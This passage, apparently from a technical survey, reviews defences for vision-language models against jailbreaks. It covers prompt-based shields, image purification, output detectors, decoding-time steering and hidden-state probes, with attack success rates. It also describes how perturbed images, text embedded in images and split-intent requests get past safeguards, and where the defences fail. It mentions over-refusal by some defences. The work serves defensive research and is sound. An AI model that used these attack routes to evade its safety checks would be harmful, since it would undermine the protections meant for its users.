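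Over-refusal is hard to remove by adding ordinary data. Ding and colleagues added about 5,000 general examples to VLGuard and found that these made the model less cautious without improving its general ability. Training on VLGuard had also lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 17 points on a test with several images per question, so the damage isn't confined to sensitive subjects. Developers have to choose the mix of training data before release, and a children's tutor and a hospital then use the same weights.

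The training runs take little compute, but someone has to repeat them. Zong and colleagues showed that visual training on apparently clean data weakens earlier safety training, so a company that adapts a safe model to its own photographs may need to repeat the safety training. A hardened CLIP fits into LLaVA because LLaVA's developers kept the original CLIP frozen. Developers of newer models often train the encoder with the rest of the model, so a hardened copy of the public encoder won't match theirs. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the finished model's own encoder instead.

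All of this training requires the model's weights. A business that rents its model doesn't have them, but it can still control what it sends to the model.

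## From 2024: screening, cleaning and rewriting inputs

Software placed between the user and the model can add an instruction to the request, clean the image, or test the request, for instance with a guard model, and refuse to forward it. Most of these input-level defences work without the model's weights, so a company can keep the same defence when it changes models. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classes two of the methods below, AdaShield and CIDER, as black-box, but UniGuard as white-box, because building it requires a model's gradients.

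### Adding a safety instruction

The simplest defence is a paragraph of text placed before the user's question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote one in *AdaShield* to defend against embedded-text attacks. The text has the model look for text or objects in the image that suggest harm, consider the image and the question together step by step, answer "I am sorry" if the content is dangerous, and otherwise carry out the request. The last instruction is there to limit over-refusal. Models refused properly only when the paragraph spelled out how to refuse.

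This fixed version, AdaShield-S, did poorly on legal, financial and medical requests, where one general guideline was not specific enough. AdaShield-A therefore uses a pool of specialised instructions, which a second language model, the "defender", writes in advance:

1. The protected model answers a malicious training query with the current instruction in front of it.
2. If the reply is harmful, the defender receives the reply and the failed instruction, and writes a new instruction with a reason for the change.
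3. The protected model tries again. The software counts the reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I am sorry".
4. The defender keeps revising until the model refuses.
5. The software tests the successful instruction on a few other queries, rephrases it, and stores the versions that still work, each with the query that prompted it.

When a user's request arrives, the software finds the most similar stored query and adds that query's instruction to the request. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes a useful refinement in which the software can leave the request unchanged if no stored query is similar enough.

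*MMJ-Bench* (2024) independently tested both versions on MM-SafetyBench with six open models. The average ASR fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the fixed instruction and to 2.0% with the pool. But the fixed instruction did better on LLaVA-1.6, where it lowered the ASR from 34.5% to 0.5%, compared with 2.9% for the pool.

A safety instruction leaves the perturbation in an image intact, and its effect on perturbation attacks varies. In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried another fixed safety instruction on LLaVA. It cut the ASR of one perturbation attack from 75% to 34%, but that of another only from 57.5% to 50%. It also reduced the share of harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly from 81.6% to 74.8%.

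### Denoising the image

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. The usual tool is DiffPure, which researchers designed in 2022 for image classifiers. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image:

xₛ = √αₛ · xₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε

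Here x₀ is the incoming image, xₛ is the image after s steps, ε is fresh random noise, and αₛ sets how much noise each step adds. After a limited number of steps, the diffusion model reverses the process to rebuild a clean image. The noise should overwhelm the attacker's small changes but leave the larger shapes for the model to work from.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tested how DiffPure affects attacks on MiniGPT-4, another open model. They used 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out abusive language and counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the reply toxic. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

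| Image | Without DiffPure | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | not given |
| Random noise added | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Attacked at 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Attacked at 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 |
| Attacked at 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 |

Purification brought the ASR to about 45%, the same as for random noise, however strong the attack was. The remaining differences between the purified images and the originals were close to Gaussian noise. At these settings, then, DiffPure turns the perturbation into noise that no longer pushes the model towards a particular reply, rather than removing it.

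Random noise still made MiniGPT-4 more toxic than an unaltered image did. The full defence, DiffPure-VLM, therefore also fine-tunes the vision encoder on safety examples and ordinary questions with noisy images. Against attacks at 32/255, purification then cut the ASR from 53.7% to 13.6% for MiniGPT-4, from 70.6% to 33.4% for InternVL2 and from 62.5% to 43.9% for LLaVA. These rates are close to the same models' rates with unaltered images, so the attack had almost no remaining effect. LLaVA's remaining 43.9% comes from the prompts and the model itself, which image cleaning cannot fix. The fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics processor, but it requires the weights, so a company that rents its model can use only the purification step.

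Estimates of how much purification reduces a model's usefulness differ. In *UniGuard* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024), DiffPure halved LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures, from 82.0% to 41.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of harmless prompts answered properly fell only from 81.6% to 78.8%. But they took their prompts from a text-only collection and paired each with a harmless image, so most of the answers probably didn't depend on the image. The *UniGuard* test is the better guide for anyone whose users ask about their photographs. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which tested defences against prompt injection through images, also found that DiffPure defended fairly well but noticeably reduced general ability.

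Much simpler cleaning may work as well as DiffPure. When Oh and colleagues attacked LLaVA with images whose perturbations had no size limit, 81.6% of replies were toxic. DiffPure reduced this to 40.4%, a slight blur to 39.0%, and heavy compression to 37.7%. With the blur, LLaVA answered 80.1% of questions about pictures correctly. However, none of these attacks took the cleaning into account, and an attacker who expected a fixed blur could include it in the optimisation.

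Later purifiers try to disturb the image less. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise gradually and uses the similarity between the image's successive vectors to decide when to stop, which saves computation and preserves more of the picture. *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (2026) extends testing beyond jailbreaks to images that make a model repeat itself at length or misidentify what they show.

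### Adding noise that favours safe replies

UniGuard turns the perturbation attacker's method around and searches for a small change to the image that makes a harmful reply less probable:

v* = argmin over v of Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | s, x_adv + v),  with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Each cᵢ is a sentence from a collection of 574 harmful strings, s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and x_adv is an image already optimised to attack the model. The result, v*, is a fixed pattern of noise that the software adds to every incoming image, tampered with or not. Oh and colleagues optimised the pattern on LLaVA, then used a similar search over words to find a 16-token suffix for the user's text. They also tried replacing the suffix with a plain sentence telling the model not to include harmful content.

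The table shows the percentage of toxic replies from LLaVA when both the image and the text were adversarial.

| Defence | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6 |
| Plain sentence only | 67.4 |
| Optimised suffix only | 56.2 |
| Image noise only, at 64/255 | 38.8 |
| Image noise and plain sentence | 25.7 |
| Image noise and optimised suffix | 25.2 |

Both channels contribute, but the optimised noise alone did no better than the slight blur, at 39.0%. The comparison doesn't include a blurred image with the plain sentence, so it doesn't show that the optimisation is worthwhile. The optimised suffix does preserve accuracy on picture questions better, at 81.8% compared with 77.2% for the plain sentence and 82.0% for the undefended model.

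Once the pattern exists, using it needs almost no computing time and no access to the protected model's weights. The pattern made on LLaVA also reduced toxic replies from MiniGPT-4, from 37.2% to 25.0%, and it helped with GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Because the pattern never changes, anyone who obtained it could optimise an attack with it already added, though Oh and colleagues expect the operator to keep it secret.

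### Cleaning both channels and adding a trained suffix

BlueSuffix combines several of these ideas. DiffPure cleans the image. A language model, either GPT-4o or the open Llama 3, rewrites the user's text in more detail without changing its meaning, which tends to break up adversarial wording and expose the request underneath. A third component then writes a short suffix for the rewritten text. This is GPT-2, a small and old language model, which Zhao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning:

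max over π of E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π is the suffix generator and y is the protected model's reply to the cleaned image, the rewritten text and the suffix. The reward R(y) is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmless and 0 if not. D_KL measures how far the generator has drifted from π_ref, a frozen copy of the original GPT-2. A penalty on this drift, with its strength set by β, keeps the generator from collapsing into one repeated phrase.

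The training used only LLaVA's replies, not its weights, and the attacks came from a method that perturbs the image and rewrites the harmful text. Against that method, BlueSuffix cut the ASR from 61.0% to 4.7% on LLaVA, from 62.3% to 9.4% on MiniGPT-4, and from about 41% to under 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in training. It reduced the ASR to zero for four other attacks, two through images and two through text. LLaVA answered 78.0% of harmless prompts properly with BlueSuffix and 81.6% without it.

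Most of the protection seems to come from the text side, since rewriting plus the suffix worked better than rewriting plus image cleaning. Rewriting alone sometimes backfired, because the more detailed prompt made a stronger jailbreak than the original. BlueSuffix was also less effective against plain harmful requests, whose ASR on MiniGPT-4 fell only from 29.2% to 17.0% on a different set of questions. With the defence on, these plain requests succeeded slightly more often in that test than the elaborate attack, which had an ASR of 14.9%.

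Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that ran the original attack again on the purified prompts, after which BlueSuffix purified the result. The ASR on LLaVA rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. A stronger test would optimise the attack through the purifiers, so the small increase is weak evidence that BlueSuffix would withstand a determined attacker.

### Comparing replies to altered copies

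Optimised attacks are often fragile. Rotating or blurring the image may stop the attack from working, while a harmless question about a dog still gets an answer about a dog. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect attacks.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of the request, up to eight in the tests, and sends each to the model. For images, it randomly chooses among rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours. It converts every reply into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity S_ij between replies i and j. Dividing each row of similarities by its total gives a distribution Q_i, which describes how reply i relates to all the others. JailGuard then compares each pair of distributions:

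D_ij = Σₖ Q_i(k) · log( Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) )

JailGuard treats the request as an attack if any D_ij reaches a threshold θ, which was 0.025 for images sent to MiniGPT-4. With three replies, if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence is about 0.004 and the request passes. If two replies are identical and the third has a similarity of only 0.5 to each, the largest divergence is about 0.22 and JailGuard blocks the request. A request that gets only refusals would pass this test because the replies are alike, so JailGuard also blocks any request for which every reply contains refusal words.

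JailGuard classified 82.9% of inputs correctly on the image dataset, which contained 200 perturbation attacks, 200 embedded-text attacks and 600 harmless requests. Labelling every input harmless would have scored 60%. Across images and text, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report over 80% accuracy on harmless samples, so nearly a fifth of them could still trigger false alarms.

The detector is limited by the model it queries. If a model complies with a harmful request in every altered copy, the replies agree and the request passes. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that JailGuard detected 94% of perturbation attacks with GPT-4V's replies but only 39.5% with LLaVA's. They attribute the gap to the weaker models' safety training. Part of it may also come from JailGuard's settings, which its designers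 recommend tuning for each model. Answering all the copies took eight to nine times as long as answering once (53 seconds instead of 6 for LLaVA). JailGuard's designers found that using four copies instead of eight reduced accuracy only slightly.

A later method, DPS, uses altered copies of the image to improve the answer rather than to block the request. According to *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), DPS takes a centre crop, a random crop and an "adaptive" crop of the image, and the model answers the question for each one. DPS then puts the three answers into a fixed correction prompt to guide the model when it answers from the full image. An attack tuned to the full image may fail on the crops, in which case the model has three sound answers to help it counter the attack. A harmless request still gets a reply,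 but the model must run four times, and a crop can cut out the detail that the user asked about.

### Watching the image move away from the text

Xu and colleagues designed CIDER, a detector that does not run the protected model. They reasoned that an image optimised to make a model answer a harmful question must take on some of the question's meaning. Using LLaVA's encoders, they confirmed that perturbed images were more similar to harmful questions than clean images were. But the similarity varied so much from question to question that a single cut-off could not separate the two kinds of image. The change in similarity after denoising did separate them, because the similarity fell steadily for perturbed images and stayed fairly stable for clean ones.

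CIDER therefore denoises the image in 350 steps and calculates its vector after every 50. It refuses the request if, for any denoised version d,

cos(E_text, E_image) − cos(E_text, E_d) > τ

where each E is a vector from the encoders and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.04. The similarities below are invented.

| Request | Before denoising | Lowest after denoising | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
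| Harmful question with a perturbed image | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Refuse |
| Harmful question with an ordinary photograph | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Harmful request written inside the image | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Harmless question about a fine detail | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 | Refuse |

The first two rows show why the drop in similarity works better than the similarity itself, since the clean photograph starts out closer to the question than the perturbed image does. When CIDER lets a harmful question through, the model has to rely on its own safety training. The last row is a false alarm.

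Xu and colleagues set τ so that 95% of clean images would pass. CIDER then detected about 80% of perturbed images, and the ASR fell from 60% to zero on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. On a second set of harmful questions, MiniGPT-4's ASR fell less, from 43.8% to 15.6%. The check added about one second per request.

Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, CIDER would refuse about 5,000 harmless requests to catch about 80 attacks if 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks. The real rate may be much higher, because the models' scores on MM-Vet fell by roughly 30%, and Xu and colleagues suspect that outright refusals caused the drop. There may have been so many refusals because they chose the threshold using clean images paired with harmful questions unrelated to the images. Ordinary users ask about what is in the picture, and denoising can blur that, so the similarity may drop even when there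 is no attack.

They also tried passing the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. This hardly affected the model's usefulness but made the defence much weaker. A more recent detector, *VALD* (2026), targets a different kind of perturbation attack, in which the model's reply is harmless in tone but wrong about the image.

### Readable text and split requests

Most of these methods depend on the attack being fragile, so they work poorly against legible text in an image. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that purifiers remove small, meaningless changes, whereas an embedded-text attack has structure and meaning. A purifier strong enough to erase a harmful sentence would also erase the hours on a parking sign. CIDER has the same limitation, and Xu and colleagues claim success only against optimised images. For embedded text they suggest optical character recognition, software that extracts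 the words from an image so that an ordinary text filter can check them. JailGuard has a better chance against embedded text, because rotating or blurring the image may make the sentence unreadable to the model and change its reply. AdaShield needs the model to read the words, which newer models do well.

Split-intent attacks are harder to stop. Given the rooftop photograph and the remark about falling, DiffPure would clean the photograph, but it would still show a rooftop. CIDER compares the image with the text, but only to find perturbations, and this photograph has none. If the model misses the danger in the original, it will probably miss it in JailGuard's rotated copies too, so its replies won't differ enough for JailGuard to flag the input.

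Zhao and colleagues trained BlueSuffix's suffix generator on replies to images and text together, so it looks better suited to the problem, but its only input when it writes a suffix is the rewritten text. It would treat the remark about falling the same way if the photograph showed a parachute. The rewriting step doesn't use the image either, and could easily expand the remark into a question about skydiving. Zhao and colleagues report that adding the suffix raised the mutual information between input and reply, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, from 4.37 to 4.47, and they take this as evidence that the suffix uses both channels. Almost any added text that influences the reply could produce such a small rise. Their "bimodal" attack keeps the harmful request in the text, so it doesn't test split intent.

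Of these defences, only AdaShield explicitly has the model judge the image and the request together, so its result depends on the model's judgement. Hu and colleagues found on VLSBench that LLaVA often judges wrongly, even with a safety instruction.

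## From 2024: checking replies and steering word choice

An attacker can hide a request in altered pixels, in text inside an image, or in the combination of an image and accompanying text, but the model still has to write the harmful answer. Checking the answer may therefore work however the request was disguised. Some output-level defences check the finished reply and replace it if it is harmful. Others steer the choice of each word as the model generates the reply.

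### Detecting and rewriting a harmful reply

Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-Protector*, first measured how an image changes the probability a model assigns to safe and harmful replies. They took questions from six categories of harm, wrote a safe and a harmful reply to each, and calculated the model's perplexity for both, which is lower for more probable text. With typed questions, perplexity averaged 1.24 for the safe replies and 1.93 for the harmful ones. With generated pictures that carried a written caption, it averaged 1.99 for the safe replies and 1.60 for the harmful ones.

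They then fine-tuned LLaVA on about 60,000 image-text pairs with safe replies. The ASR on pictures of text rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.6%, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 62.0% to 49.2%. Zong and colleagues got far better results from VLGuard's 3,000 examples, so this training set probably caused the failure, rather than safety training in general.

MLLM-Protector leaves the original model alone and adds two others after it. The harm detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number. Its training loss is

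L = −Σᵢ [ hᵢ log φ(aᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 − φ(aᵢ)) ]

where aᵢ is a reply, hᵢ is 1 if the reply is harmless and 0 if not, and φ(aᵢ) is the detector's estimate that it is harmless. The detector receives neither the image nor the question. If it flags a reply, a 7-billion-parameter "detoxifier" takes the typed question and the harmful reply and writes a safe version, which can stay on the subject better than a stock refusal.

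On MM-SafetyBench, this cut the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's ASR from 61.1% to 6.7% for pictures of text and to 13.1% for captioned pictures. On FigStep, the ASR fell from 79.3% to 6.3%. With captioned pictures, the ASR for illegal activity fell to zero, but for pornography it fell only from 53.2% to 42.2%. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) also reports that a plain safety instruction did better than the detector in most categories.

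The detector caught 99.9% of harmful replies in a validation set of conversations about images, but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones. On SafeRLHF, a collection of text-only replies, it missed 18% of the harmful ones. False alarms do less damage here than in a defence that refuses to answer, because the user still gets a rewritten answer. LLaVA's accuracy on GQA fell only from 62.0% to 60.8%, and its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 30.9.

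A separate detector can also apply a different standard in each product, with no need to retrain the main model. Pi and colleagues give the example of sexual advice, which a medical service should allow and a service for children should not.

### Answering again without the image

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, avoided training any extra models. They collected 1,000 of LLaVA's replies, half of them unsafe, and asked LLaVA to classify them. It was right more than 95% of the time, whether or not it also received the image. The model could recognise harmful replies that it had failed to avoid writing. Their method, ECSO, uses this ability in four steps:

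1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The model receives the request again with its own answer and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the software sends it to the user.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image, with the user's question in front of it so that the description covers what the question needs.
4. The software removes the image, and the model answers from the description under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

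After the third step, any harmful writing in the image has become ordinary text, which the language model's safety training covers. On eight MM-SafetyBench categories, LLaVA's share of harmless replies rose from about 48% to 90.3% for pictures of text, and from about 49% to 86.4% for captioned pictures. (The starting averages printed in the paper, 31.7% and 32.1%, match neither its category figures nor its stated gains.) The eight categories exclude five on which even text-only models did poorly.

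Gou and colleagues consider removing the image the key to their method. To test this, they kept the image alongside the description. On VLSafe, which pairs harmful typed questions with harmless pictures, the share of harmless replies fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The full method had raised that share by 71.3 points, so the gain with the image present was still about 65 points. Most of the gain on VLSafe must therefore come from the self-check, the description and the added instruction. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image usually carries the harmful content.

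A description always leaves something out. In an example from Gou and colleagues, a model was asked about the positions of two elephants. It answered correctly when it had been given the question before describing the image, because the description then mentioned the positions, but incorrectly when it relied on a general caption that omitted them. Small print, shades of colour and the layout of a diagram are likely to be lost in the same way. A perturbed image can also cause errors in the description, since the same encoder processes the image.

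Ordinary users lose this detail only when the model wrongly flags its own answer. The false-alarm rate was between zero and 4.6% across five models and three benchmarks, and LLaVA's MM-Vet score hardly changed. But in a later test in *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ECSO cut Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 16.1, while the newer Qwen3-VL's score rose from 46.6 to 47.5. Qwen2.5-VL may have flagged many harmless answers and then worked from descriptions that lacked the necessary detail.

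### Amplifying a safety instruction

Instead of repairing a finished answer, software can change the scores from which the model picks each token. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, noticed that a safety instruction in the prompt moves the logits in the right direction, but often not far enough. Their method runs the model with and without the instruction and multiplies the difference:

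P(next token) = softmax( ℓ_S + α (ℓ_S − ℓ₀) )

Here ℓ_S is the logit with the instruction, ℓ₀ is the logit without it, and α sets the amplification. Gao and colleagues used α = 4. The invented example below shows the calculation for a three-word vocabulary.

| First word of reply | ℓ₀ | ℓ_S | Difference | CoCA's logit | Probability without instruction | With instruction | With CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
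| Sure | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| The | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 24% | 25% | 14% |
| Sorry | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 9% | 15% | 63% |

For "Sorry", the new logit is 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5. The instruction alone leaves "Sure" far ahead, but CoCA makes "Sorry" the most probable word. If a harmless question produces nearly the same logits with or without the instruction, CoCA has little difference to amplify, so the answer hardly changes.

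The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's ASR on pictures of text averaged 57% over six categories of MM-SafetyBench. The instruction alone reduced it to 43%, and CoCA reduced it to 25%. CoCA was less effective on pictures containing both a scene and text, where it reduced the average from 62% to 48%. On FigStep, CoCA reduced the ASR from 76.0% to 42.7%.

CoCA's results depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. With a short instruction not to provide answers related to illegal activities, CoCA cut the ASR for such requests from 52.5% to 18.5%. A longer version added a list of examples, including violence, drug trafficking and fraud. It reduced the ASR to 41.2% on its own, but with CoCA the ASR was 54.6%, slightly higher than with no defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that a complex instruction produces a confusing difference in the logits, which CoCA amplifies.

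The CoCA paper reports that the method preserves ordinary abilities, and most of its results support this. With CoCA, LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose from 31.6 to 32.8, and its accuracy on GQA fell by only 0.6 points. However, its score on the reasoning part of the MME benchmark fell by about 10%, from 355.7 to 319.3.

### Scoring words with a second model

CoCA can only amplify a preference that the model already has. Immune brings in a second model that scores text for safety, called a reward model. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Immune*, take the ten most probable next tokens and adjust their probabilities:

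π_new(z | s) = (1/Z) · π(z | s) · exp( Q(s, z) / α )

Here s is the request and the reply so far, z is a candidate token, π is the original model's probability, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Q is the average safety score that the finished reply would get if the model continued from z. With α = 1, if one token's Q is 2 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other token is multiplied by about 7.4.

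Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three sampled replies was harmful, a stricter test than judging one reply. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against LLaVA-1.5, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Immune |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the typed text | 56.4 | 2.1 |
| Embedded text (FigStep) | 58.6 | 4.2 |
| Perturbed image, at 16/255 | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Perturbed image, no limit | 67.3 | 17.0 |

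Immune worked well against all these attacks, as a defence that acts on the output should. It worked less well on other models. On the typed jailbreaks, it only reduced the ASR of the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 from 70.6% to 32.9%. Immune can only choose among tokens that the original model proposes, so it can do little if all ten lead to harmful replies. Average MM-Vet scores across the tested models fell only slightly, from 34.07 to 33.75.

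Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to act during decoding. Safety training has to fix the model before the attacker writes a prompt, whereas a decoding defence can respond to the prompt it receives. If R is the safety of the reply, π the model's behaviour and p the prompt, then

max over π of min over p of R(π, p) ≤ min over p of max over π of R(π, p)

The defender commits first on the left and second on the right, so the defender does at least as well by moving second. But this advantage depends on finding the safest behaviour for each new prompt. Immune applies a fixed rule with a fixed reward model, and an attacker who knows both can search for prompts that make the reward model score harmful text highly. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model can be attacked, and they did not test Immune against attackers who know about it.

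### Choosing among sentences

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) applies the correction only if both the image and the model's reply look unsafe. It first uses CLIP to compare the image with a written list of unsafe subjects. In a test with 100 ordinary photographs and 100 images from MM-SafetyBench, the two groups had clearly different similarity scores. After the image check, the model writes a complete reply, and a text reward model scores it. Requiring both checks to flag a problem gave the best balance between safety and usefulness of the combinations tested.

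The intervention discards the first reply and starts a new one with a fixed opening such as "As an AI assistant,". This often leads the model to refuse, but Ding, Li and Zhang found that the model could still continue with "However" and give a harmful answer. ETA therefore has the model generate several versions of each sentence and keeps the one that scores best for safety and helpfulness. The researchers report that ETA cut the rate of unsafe replies by 87.5% in cross-modal attacks. GPT-4 judged its replies at least as helpful as the alternatives in 96.6% of comparisons.

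Requiring both checks to flag a problem reduces unnecessary changes, but a harmful reply about a harmless-looking picture reaches the user unchanged. An ordinary photograph with a small perturbation could pass the image check, as could the rooftop photograph from the split-intent example.

### Correcting with a probe

Zeng and colleagues replaced the reward model with a much smaller component, a linear probe. It is a simple classifier that reads the main model's hidden states:

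s = Wᵀ Cᵀ (h − m) + b

Here h is a hidden state, m is the average hidden state over the training requests, and W and b are learned weights. C reduces the difference between h and m to the four directions in which the training states vary most. The probe learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When the request is harmful, the state after a refusing word gets a higher score than the state after a complying word. At each step, SafeSteer takes the most probable candidate tokens, computes the hidden state each would produce, and chooses among the tokens by the probe's scores instead of the model's probabilities.

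SafeSteer also adds a correction to the hidden state of a request that the probe classifies as harmful, so it is partly a representation-level defence. The table shows SafeSteer's results.

| Model | FigStep ASR, before and after | MM-SafetyBench ASR, before and after | MM-Vet score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.8 → 23.4 | 37.6 → 30.4 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 → 1.8 | 15.1 → 1.8 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
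| Qwen3-VL | 12.6 → 0.6 | 2.7 → 0.7 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as 33.4% on average, but that figure is the drop in percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL on FigStep, the largest in the table. LLaVA improved much less, probably because a probe can only use distinctions that the model already makes. The MM-Vet results may also be unreliable, because the harmless examples in the data used to study the probe came from MM-Vet. If the final probe was trained on them too, its training data included many of the test questions. More encouragingly, Qwen2.5-VL's refusals of harmless VLGuard requests fell from 21.3% to 15.4%.

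The probe separates harmful replies from refusals well over the first few tokens, but less well as the reply gets longer. Applying it for more steps added little safety, which Zeng and colleagues explain by noting that a model that begins by refusing usually continues to refuse. ETA had reported many exceptions, in which a refusal turned into a harmful answer after "However". A probe that works best at the start of a reply is poorly suited to catching these.

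### Delay and streaming

Chat assistants usually stream their replies, showing the words as the model writes them. MLLM-Protector, ECSO and ETA can check a reply only once it is complete. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL without a defence wrote about 98 tokens per second, so with a 1,000-token reply the user would wait about ten seconds before the check began. If the software streams the reply anyway, the user may read the harmful part before the detector flags it. Checking each sentence before showing it would shorten the wait, but a detector could then miss harm that emerges only over several sentences.

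CoCA, Immune and SafeSteer adjust tokens before the user sees them, so they work with streaming. The table compares the time each defence takes with the undefended model's time. Zeng and colleagues measured ECSO, MLLM-Protector and SafeSteer on Qwen2.5-VL, and Ghosal and colleagues measured CoCA and Immune on LLaVA-1.5.

| Defence | Time (undefended model = 1) | Works with streaming | What the defender needs |
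|---|---|---|---|
| ECSO | 3.4 | No | Ability to send further requests to the model |
| MLLM-Protector | 2.1 | No | The reply, and two extra models |
| CoCA | 2.0 | Yes | Next-token scores |
| Immune | 1.4 | Yes | Next-token scores, and a reward model |
| SafeSteer | 1.05 | Yes | Hidden states |

How much time ECSO and MLLM-Protector add depends on how many replies they flag, because only flagged replies need a second answer or a rewrite. CoCA doubles the time because it runs the model twice for every token. Immune's delay varies with the model. On Qwen-VL, which is older than Qwen2.5-VL, replies took 2.4 times as long as with no defence. SafeSteer is the fastest of the five, but a company that rents its model can usually use only ECSO or MLLM-Protector.

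### Replies that look harmless

A user can ask for a harmful answer in a code or an uncommon language, and a detector trained on ordinary prose may miss it. A model that can write in a code might also recognise the harm when ECSO prompts it to judge its own answer. But Gou and colleagues measured this ability on 1,000 replies from LLaVA's normal output, so their 95% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work on coded text.

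Other replies are harmful only in context, like the cheerful answer to the rooftop photograph. MLLM-Protector's detector and Immune's reward model would probably miss it, because neither receives the image. ECSO has a better chance because the model checks the reply together with the image and the remark. If it flags the reply as unsafe, it describes the image in words, which puts the rooftop and the remark into one text, where ordinary safety training can apply to both. Otherwise, ECSO sends the cheerful reply unchanged.

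CoCA and SafeSteer also use information from the image, through the logits and hidden states, but they too depend on the model's own understanding of the situation.

### Replies that contain pictures

Some models now produce images as well as text, and the two may be harmful in combination even when each seems harmless alone. Suppose a model writes "The polling station on Elm Street is closed today because of flooding" and adds a realistic picture of a flooded street. A text filter would probably pass the sentence, and an image filter would pass the picture. If the claim is false, the sentence and picture together could keep people from voting.

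*UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for such cases. It has 495 requests in seven categories, chosen because a picture would make the resulting text more harmful. Of these, 403 come from MM-SafetyBench, and Luo and colleagues wrote the other 92 about disinformation, such as forged documents. GPT-4o-mini judged text and image together on a scale from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Across five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the ASR ranged from 24% to 44% with baseline prompts and from 66% to 98% with prompts designed to get past the safeguards. These models are no longer current, and Luo and colleagues tested no new defence.

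They describe the usual protection as one filter for the generated text, F_T(T), and another for the generated image, F_I(I). A defence against combined harm needs a check F(T, I) that reads both. The GPT-4o-mini judge is a check of this kind, though its accuracy as a filter is untested. Such a check would delay the text, because the software would have to hold it until the image was ready. For disinformation, the check would also need facts from outside the reply, such as whether Elm Street had flooded.

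## From 2024: reading and steering internal representations

ECSO relies on a model's ability to recognise harm in its own replies. A model can therefore contain the information that something is dangerous and still comply. Representation-level defences look for this information while the model runs, usually in its hidden states. Some block the request when they find it, and others change the hidden states so that the model refuses.

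In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information remains after an attack. For each layer of a model, they trained a small classifier to estimate from the hidden state whether a request was unsafe. The training data contained plain harmful requests and harmless ones, but no jailbreaks. When they ran jailbreaks through the model, the classifiers' estimates of danger were lower than for plain harmful requests but clearly higher than for harmless ones. The hidden states therefore still contained some information about the harm, even though the attacks had changed the model's answer.

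### Where the safety information sits

A defence of this kind has to read the right part of the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models for individual neurons (single numbers that a layer computes) that cause refusals. They first used a simple classifier to find neurons whose values differed between requests the model refused and those it answered. They then replaced each candidate's value with its average over harmless requests, and kept the neuron if this made a refusal less probable. Because other neurons can cause refusals when one is silenced, they silenced the confirmed neurons and searched again, for three rounds in all.

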